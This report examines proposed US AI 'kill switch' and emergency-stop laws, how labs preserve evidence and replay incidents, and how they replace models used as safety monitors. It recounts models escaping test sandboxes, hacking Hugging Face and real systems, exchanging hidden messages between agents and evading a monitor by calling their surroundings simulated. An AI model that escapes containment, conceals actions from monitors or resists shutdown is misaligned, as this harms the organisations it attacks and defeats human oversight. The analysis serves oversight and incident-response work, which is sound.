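Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026 (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Hashim and Irwin report that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

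The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing but does not mention derivatives. A large model's computing cost presumably counts toward the total for a fine-tuned copy, but a small model trained on the large one's outputs might fall below the threshold.

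A company is a "covered entity" only if it operates such a system, offers it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It is unclear whether this lets orders cover unreleased models. On one reading, a lab that sells any large model is a covered entity, and the Secretary can then issue orders about all its large models. On the other, the company has to meet all three conditions for the same system, so orders can't cover a model it hasn't released. The second reading fits the grammar better, and it would exclude models during the months of internal use before release. The Secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the agency might resolve this.

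Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider requiring gentler measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving operations to a backup or an earlier version. That last measure would help a safety team whose monitoring depends on the model, but the Secretary doesn't have to require it.

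The emergency power begins once the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
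- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second definition requires actual harm. Suppose a coding assistant inside a lab hides a failed test from its monitoring system. The system detects this and nobody is hurt, but the third definition appears to fit, and the company must report the event within 15 days. The Secretary could then order the company to stop the model.

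None of this applies to events in red-teaming or other structured testing. The exception is sensible, because otherwise a lab that tried to provoke concealment and succeeded would create grounds for shutting down its own model. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. But in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Once a model does that, the Secretary could fairly argue that the controlled test has ended and a covered incident has begun.

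The testing exception also doesn't protect safety work once the Secretary issues an order, because it only affects what counts as an incident. The Kill Switch Act as introduced has no safety exemption from the order itself. An instruction to stop inference would cover everyone, ending red-teaming, replay and interpretability along with service to customers. Staff could still read logs. An order that only terminated "user access" might not apply to researchers, but the bill does not define "user", and an employee who types a prompt could well be one.

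The best argument for a narrower order comes from the requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A company could offer to run the model only on isolated machines, for named researchers, and argue that banning even that use would be disproportionate. The Secretary could agree, but would have no duty to consider safety research in particular.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify users and operators, and confirm that it has complied. The bill does not define telemetry, so a company could dispute whether it includes full conversations or only usage records. Preserving the weights protects future research, but the duty to preserve them does not include permission to run the model. An investigator could therefore have a complete copy of the model that caused the incident and be unable to replay the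 incident.

The Secretary must then verify that the company complied, through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The clause does not require anyone to find out why the model misbehaved. A separate report to Congress covers the Secretary's determination, the actions ordered and the company concerned.

The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. Safety teams would have only those two days to find out which studies and monitors depend on the model and explain why some should continue. The Secretary has five days to decide, and if the Secretary does not respond by then, the petition counts as refused. The company may go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline to rule. The order has no end date, and once the 48 hours have passed, the bill provides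 no other procedure for asking the agency to narrow it.

Violating an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must give notice and a chance for a hearing, and weigh factors such as good faith and voluntary disclosure. A trivial violation or technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception should cover a forgotten script that runs a scheduled test overnight, but it would not cover a team that kept experimenting because it thought the work was important.

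### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two versions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version that Obernolte has not formally joined. The July text deals with internal use in more detail than the Kill Switch Act does.

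Under Section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from writing production code but let twelve named researchers study it on isolated machines. The Secretary could also stop all work with the model, including research, because the section doesn't require a research exception.

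The July text covers derivatives most fully. Unless the order provides otherwise, it applies to any model made by changing the original's weights, including by fine-tuning, compression or merging. It also applies to any model developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations.

This is meant to stop a company from evading the order by training a near-copy and carrying on. But it could also cover safety tools. Anthropic's June repair depended on a new safeguard classifier. If engineers trained such a classifier largely on examples from the suspended model, it would be a derived model, and the order would suspend it too. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with probes, which are small models they train on another model's activations to detect things like signs of deception. An official who wanted a company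 to repair its safeguards would have to exempt these tools explicitly.

A suspension of deployment alone should not affect outside evaluators, because the bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. Their position is less clear if the order also suspends internal use, a term the bill does not define. An evaluator might claim to be neither a customer nor part of the company, but relying on this would be risky, since the order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts "in concert" with the developer.

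The time limits are much better for researchers than those in the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary can start with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order lapses within 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

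The company has ten days to apply for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The company can also ask at any time for the order to be lifted "in whole or in part", and get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift any part that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which is the closest thing to a safety exemption in any of the American texts. A red team that could show its work was safely contained would have a legal claim to resume it, although two weeks is a long time to wait during an investigation. Courts can review a final order but mostly cannot review a provisional one.

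Penalties can reach $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. Someone who is unsure whether an experiment is allowed will probably not run it.

*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes Section 8 as the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 might still not prevent another letter like the one in June. That letter was based on possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, and the Commerce Department could argue that this is a different ground, to which that limit does not apply.

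The revised version is the least prescriptive of three major bills that Hashim and colleagues compare. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's safety practices. But it lets the government block dangerous models and, unlike the July text, leaves stronger state laws in place. For anyone working from the revised version, three of the July provisions are especially worth checking: the power to limit an order by purpose, the clause on derived models, and the 14-day deadline for partial relief.

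### The newer bills and Anthropic's draft

The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into a company's internal work. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the government could halt a model before it had evaluators in place who might advise it on what to leave running.

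The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues take this to mean that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would also affect automated safety research, unless CAISI distinguished it from other AI research. Their comparison focuses on testing and stop powers and does not describe an exemption for research.

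Senator Adam Schiff's office announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A release licence would not restrict internal use by default. The bill also includes a power to block dangerous models, which needs closer reading because "block" might mean stopping a launch or stopping all use of the model.

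Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public.

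Critics object that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model running. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also thinks it would make it harder than it is now for a court to block a frontier model. The procedure would help safety work, though. Before an order took effect, the company could tell a judge which research it would interrupt, and the judge could word the order to let that research continue. But the procedure would also cause delay in an emergency, when a dangerous model might keep running while the lawyers argue. Hashim credits the draft with useful provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, both of which concern what happens inside a lab. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law.

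### The answers side by side

The first table applies the six questions to the four powers whose terms are detailed enough to answer them.

| Question | Export-control letter, June 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; controls now lifted | Law | Bill | Bill, since revised |
| Which model? | Two named models; copies probably included | General-purpose models on the EU market | Systems above $100 million in computing; derivatives not mentioned | Named models, modified copies and later models trained on them |
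| Which people? | Foreign persons, including staff | The provider and those it supplies | Everyone, if the order stops inference | Anyone the order specifies |
| Which operations? | Exports and transfers, which the government took to include inference | Supply to others; possibly internal use, through demands to reduce risk | Inference, user access or the whole system; not reading logs | Any part of development, deployment or internal use |
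| Which places? | Worldwide, and foreign persons inside the US | The EU market | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Until when? | No end date | No fixed period | No end date | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Who can grant relief? | Commerce Department | Commission, then EU courts | Homeland Security within 48 hours, then an appeals court | Commerce Department, then a district court |

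The June letter would have required a licence for a Canadian researcher in San Francisco to record activations from a fine-tuned copy of a suspended model, but an American at the next desk could have run the same experiment without one. A stop-inference order under the Kill Switch Act would bar both of them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the copy is covered unless the order excludes it, but both researchers could run the experiment if the order allowed this kind of research. A withdrawal from the European market would probably affect neither of them.

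The remaining rules and proposals differ mostly in whether they deal with internal use at all, and in who could stop a model.

| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Internal use | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Risk framework and regular summaries to the state | No official, under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Follows California's approach | No official, under this law |
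| SI Force deadline | Executive action | External auditors by 31 December | Would need a separate legal basis |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing before internal deployment | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Licence applies to release | Federal regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | July text covered it expressly | Federal regulator |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft, under revision | Provisions on containment and automated research | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

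## Preserving evidence and investigating an incident

Under the Kill Switch Act, a stop order would follow an incident, just when the company needs to find out what went wrong. Investigators can do part of that work from records, but they have to run the model for the rest. They can do neither unless staff save the right material in the first hours.

Two groups of incidents in 2026 provide the best public evidence of how such investigations go. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. They had been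 told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

### The first hours

Staff should start with the exact weights that were running, because another version of the model may behave differently. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a copy saved before training finished), and another involved a research model used only internally. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that drove most of the intrusion. Quarantine prevents ordinary use but keeps the weights so that staff can replay the incident later.

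The weights alone are not enough to reproduce what a model did. Staff also need to freeze:

- the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the instructions for the particular task;
- the tool settings, including the programs, passwords and network connections the model could use;
- the safeguards, with the version and settings of each filter or monitor and a note of any that were off;
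- the logs, including replies from other systems and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works;
- the test environment, with its machines, files and network configuration.

Missing evidence can change an investigation's conclusion. In the Opus 4.6 incident, Anthropic found that the model had tried to abandon an impossible task but couldn't, because the abort command didn't work. It tried seven more times. An investigator who had the weights and the prompt but not the tool settings might have replayed the task with a working abort command and seen the model behave much better.

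Companies usually delete logs automatically after a fixed period, to save storage and protect users' privacy. Once an incident is discovered, someone has to pause this deletion at once and keep logs from far more than the day of the incident. Anthropic found the January 2026 Opus 4.6 incident in August. The security alert that uncovered OpenAI's breach came on 19 July, 68 days after the first in a series of messages between agents (models that carry out tasks by using tools). A company that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the earliest logs in OpenAI's case and all the logs from the Opus 4.6 incident. The saved logs may include customers' conversations, so fewer people should be able to read them while deletion is paused.

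Some evidence disappears without anyone at the company deleting it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the practice machine shut itself down after 24 hours, as designed. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository, which removed it within an hour. Investigators need to ask early for copies from outside parties.

Stopping a system can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, and a cloud provider may discard a rented machine's disk when the machine stops. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. The security team cleared those messages when it rebuilt the server in July, but the company had first taken the compromised server offline and preserved its storage, according to OpenAI's technical report.

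If there is time, staff should disconnect the system from the network to prevent further damage, then copy its memory and disk before shutting it down. If the system could still cause serious harm during the copying, they should shut it down immediately and accept that some evidence may be lost. A regulator who demands a shutdown within minutes makes that loss more likely.

### What investigators can learn from records

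The table separates the questions that investigators can answer from records from those that require a model.

| Question | What investigators need |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Logs |
| Whom did it harm? | Logs, including those of the organisations harmed |
| Would a monitor have noticed? | Logs and the monitor |
| How often does the behaviour recur? | The model involved |
| What triggers it? | The model involved |
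| Did the model take its surroundings to be real? | The model involved; logs give a partial answer |
| Does a fix work? | The repaired model or safeguard, and usually the original for comparison |
| Did training contribute? | Training records and earlier checkpoints |

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion. But it did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, while investigating its own security alert. It dated the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and found that agents had downloaded four private code repositories.

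Investigators also don't need to run the model to reconstruct how people responded. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. The people leading the response had not realised what the messages meant.

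Reading records on a large scale takes a model of some kind. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts, including the Opus 4.6 run, so the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned these for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. If an order had barred Anthropic from using its best model, the search could have continued with another, though perhaps less accurately.

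Saved transcripts are also enough to test whether a monitor would have noticed an incident. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript without running the model again. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor, which was also a language model. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

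Someone has to run a model to predict what it will do after a safeguard blocks it. In limited tests with another safeguard, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking.

The chain of thought is the easiest part of the record to misread. In July, Anthropic concluded from Claude's written reasoning that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after rerunning the models and examining their internals, it withdrew that explanation and judged that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account. If an order had cut off Anthropic's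 access to the models and left it with only its logs, it might not have corrected the July explanation.

### How many replays are enough

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. A single replay therefore reveals little about behaviour that occurs only sometimes. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run does not show it is 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

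1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the behaviour occurs in 2 percent of runs, investigators who do ten runs have about an 82 percent chance of never seeing it (0.98^10). With 150 runs, they have about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98^150).

| True rate of the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | Chance of seeing it in 150 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
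| 2% | 18% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 14% | 2,995 |

Ten clean runs are poor evidence that a model is safe. After 150, investigators can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 2 percent, but a rate of 1 percent would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million runs.

Measuring a rate takes more runs than detecting the behaviour. At a true rate of 2 percent, 150 runs produce three cases on average, but could easily produce one or six. Investigators would need about 2,300 runs of each version to show reliably, by the usual statistical standards, that a fix has cut the rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. They could not make that comparison if regulators permitted only a few dozen runs.

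Some behaviour is common enough to find quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 90 percent chance of including at least one such case.

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so replaying one in full 150 times would take roughly 1,500 to 5,100 hours of model time. Anthropic mostly restarted from selected moments in a transcript instead. It ran the model for one or more further steps, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the network's replies. Replays from the same moment share the same earlier events, so investigators could run a thousand of them and learn a lot about that moment but little about how a fresh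 attempt at the task would go.

### What Anthropic learned by running the models again

Anthropic's replays of the incident were less reassuring than the log. In the log, the internal research model identified the system it had entered as a real company's, declared it out of bounds and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of runs. Anthropic could not tell whether the model would eventually have stopped in the other runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely.

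Researchers edited the transcripts to find out what triggered the behaviour, then checked whether the models changed course. Opus 4.7's main error was to assume that it had permission. It had already written that its target was a real company, and further proof of this made almost no difference. It acted against the target in about 69 percent of unedited replays and 67 percent of those with the added proof. The rate fell to 23 percent when a notice said that access was forbidden, and in nearly all of those cases the model read information without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

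Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In replays from one point in its transcript, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 percent of the time, and stronger evidence that the network was real raised this to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only after an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

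These findings point to different fixes. Clearer limits on permission would help with Opus 4.7, but a warning at the start of a long task would probably lose its effect on Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that results like these depend on how researchers edit a transcript, and that it has less experience interpreting them than interpreting written reasoning.

It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 believed its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so during the task.

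Researchers also paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be harming anyone. It acknowledged the possibility in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when they told it the operators would not see the reply. But the wording of the question affected the answers, and interpretability tools gave only weak evidence of unspoken doubts. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

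Another model could not have replaced Mythos 5 in these experiments. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back about 23 percent of the time. Most other Claude models placed at the same point in the same transcript held back more than half the time, and Opus 5 did so every time.

Researchers built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether newer models had improved. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is more informative than the exact figures.

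Anthropic identified a training decision it now considers a mistake, though it found no single cause in the training. Before finishing Mythos 5, it had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Researchers returned to a checkpoint from midway through training and continued from there with more of these exercises. The resulting model reasoned with less bias than the finished Mythos 5. The researchers could not have made this comparison if the company had saved only the finished weights.

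OpenAI describes an analysis based on records of reasoning, actions and outputs from training and testing. Its researchers found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. They also found that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks contributed to the breach, but researchers would have to run the model to find out whether a way to give up would have prevented it. Anthropic tried this with its own research model. Its researchers replayed the moment when the model lost its target and offered it an approved way to end the task, which it accepted every time.

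### Cutting off the live internet

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and reported minimal real-world impact.

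Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The lab chose this suspension itself and limited it to web access, so researchers could still run the model, replay incidents and study its internals.

Cutting off a model's internet access only works if someone checks that the connection is off. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, the models were already supposed to be offline, so a rule against internet access would not have prevented those incidents.

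Working offline also makes results harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. Researchers could not tell how the models would have acted on the real internet. Without live access, researchers will face this problem more often and learn less about how a model behaves on websites that real people run.

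### The case for stopping replay

Replay deliberately recreates the conditions of an incident, so it may repeat the harm. With 150 runs, investigators have a 95 percent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 2 percent of runs. If that behaviour can reach real systems, they have the same chance of causing harm. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model's actions affected real people and organisations. OpenAI restarted its tests after blocking the weaknesses it had found, and the Hugging Face intrusion followed within days. If a company has just lost control of one test, a regulator would have reason to doubt its promise that the next will be safe.

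This is a strong argument against replay on any machine that might have a connection to the outside. It is much weaker against Anthropic's partial replays, in which the model's commands never went to a real system. A regulator could allow partial replays and delay full ones until someone has checked that the machine is isolated.

The company is also investigating itself. It chooses which moments to replay, which edits to make and which results to publish, and it benefits commercially from a mild conclusion. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade its replays and could not check all the grades by hand.

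OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the agents' later intrusion into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the limits of the investigation alarmed them more than the incident itself. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

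Without replay, a company would still be interpreting its own logs, so its account would be no more independent. Anthropic's first reading of its logs was more favourable to its models than the one it reached after replay. Publishing the records would help more. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for the industry to study. To check the replays as well, outsiders would need access to the model.

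Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. While assembling files for METR, staff found the transcripts that Anthropic's own search had missed in July.

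## Replacing the model where it does the safety work

Anthropic's wider search for incidents relied on Claude to read what the first scan flagged. Labs now give their strongest models many such jobs, and a suspension stops them all at once. Unlike a replay, these jobs don't require a particular model, so a lab can give them to an older one. The loss then depends on how much worse the older model is and how long the switch takes.

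### The jobs a lab would have to reassign

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public service.

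Anthropic also has a Claude model grade its coding agents' sessions to measure how often the agents succeed. A lab that loses its grader partway through a series of these measurements has to regrade some earlier sessions with the replacement. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the scores came from the agents or from the new grader.

Models do some safety research almost by themselves. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result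 did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even with those limits, a team that lost such agents would run far fewer experiments.

A gap in monitoring would do more harm than a gap in the model's other safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both asynchronous monitoring, in which a model reads logs after an agent has acted, and measures that block an action before it happens. After the cybersecurity incidents, the company extended its monitoring of logs to most other internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

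### Where the monitoring loss falls

When an order suspends a model that a lab uses as a monitor, the other models it monitored lose that monitor, and so do any copies of the suspended model that still run for exempt partners. In June, for example, Opus 4.8 kept serving customers throughout the suspension. If Anthropic had been using Mythos 5 to monitor it, Opus 4.8 would have kept running with a weaker monitor or none.

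A lab may also use its remaining models more. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and confined it to higher-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the effect on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Over the next week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI imposed this restriction on itself, but a lab under a government order would have the same reason to keep its computers in use, so its remaining models could be doing more work while its ability to monitor them gets worse.

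The monitoring may not have been very good to begin with. In October, METR published an outside check of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

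If METR is right, losing some monitoring for a few weeks in July would have added little risk, because the models could not have done catastrophic harm anyway. The same loss would add more risk with more capable models.

### Preparing a fallback

Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after it received the June letter. That is too little time to choose and test a replacement monitor, so a lab has to do both in advance. It should first list every automated job that uses its strongest model, because engineers may have forgotten about a script that runs at night.

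The fallback needs to be a model that the same order is unlikely to cover. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so neither could have replaced the other. A fine-tuned copy has the same problem. An order against one lab would not cover a competitor's model, but the lab would have to send the competitor private logs. The lab could keep its logs private by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, provided the model is good enough for the work.

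A weaker monitor will probably miss more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned software task, and another model tried to detect this by reviewing their actions. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of agent and monitor. To find out how much accuracy would drop with a particular fallback model, the lab has to test it on its own agents and logs.

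The lab should run both monitors on the same transcripts and compare the share of harmful transcripts each one flags and the share of harmless ones it flags (its false-alarm rate). Harmful transcripts can come from past incidents and from tests in which staff deliberately build a misbehaving model. Twenty harmful transcripts are too few. Suppose the two monitors disagree on four of the twenty, and the fallback is wrong all four times. If the monitors were equally good, the four disagreements would still all go the same way one time in eight. With a hundred harmful transcripts and twenty disagreements, all against the fallback, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. To compare false-alarm rates, the lab needs tens of thousands of harmless transcripts, because a good monitor flags so few of them.

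Varying what the monitor reads may also help. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the monitor's input. A lab might recover more by changing the input than it lost by replacing the monitor's model, though written reasoning can help a monitor in other cases.

After the switch, staff must keep checking that the fallback works. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to stop misuse for chemical and biological weapons. A hurried switch makes such gaps more likely. To test the monitor, staff can add a few transcripts they know to be harmful to each day's logs and confirm that it flags them. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which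 is an easy mistake when hundreds of people are moving their work to another model in one afternoon.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab's agents produce a million transcripts a day, of which 20 are harmful. The usual monitor detects 90 percent of the harmful ones, so it misses 2 a day. The fallback monitor detects 70 percent, so it misses 6. Over an 18-day suspension, the lab would miss 108 harmful transcripts instead of 36.

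This difference would barely change overall accuracy. If each monitor also raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless transcripts, both classify about 99.9 percent of all transcripts correctly. A lab that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the fallback was just as good.

Most monitors give each transcript a score, and staff review those above a threshold. The lab can lower the threshold until the fallback catches 18 again, but the fallback will then flag more harmless transcripts. The table assumes that false alarms rise to 0.5 percent and that a person needs five minutes to check each flag.

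| Per day | Usual monitor | Fallback | Fallback with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts caught | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Harmful transcripts missed | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours of human checking | 85 | 85 | 418 |

If each reviewer works eight hours a day, the lower threshold requires about 52 reviewers instead of 11. A lab that cannot find 41 more people has to accept more misses or reduce the activity that needs monitoring.

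Extra reviewers should choose which transcripts to read instead of sampling at random. Someone who read 1,000 random transcripts every day would find only about two of the fallback's misses a year. Reviewers will find more among transcripts that scored just below the threshold, and they can prevent more damage by reading those of agents with permission to change important code.

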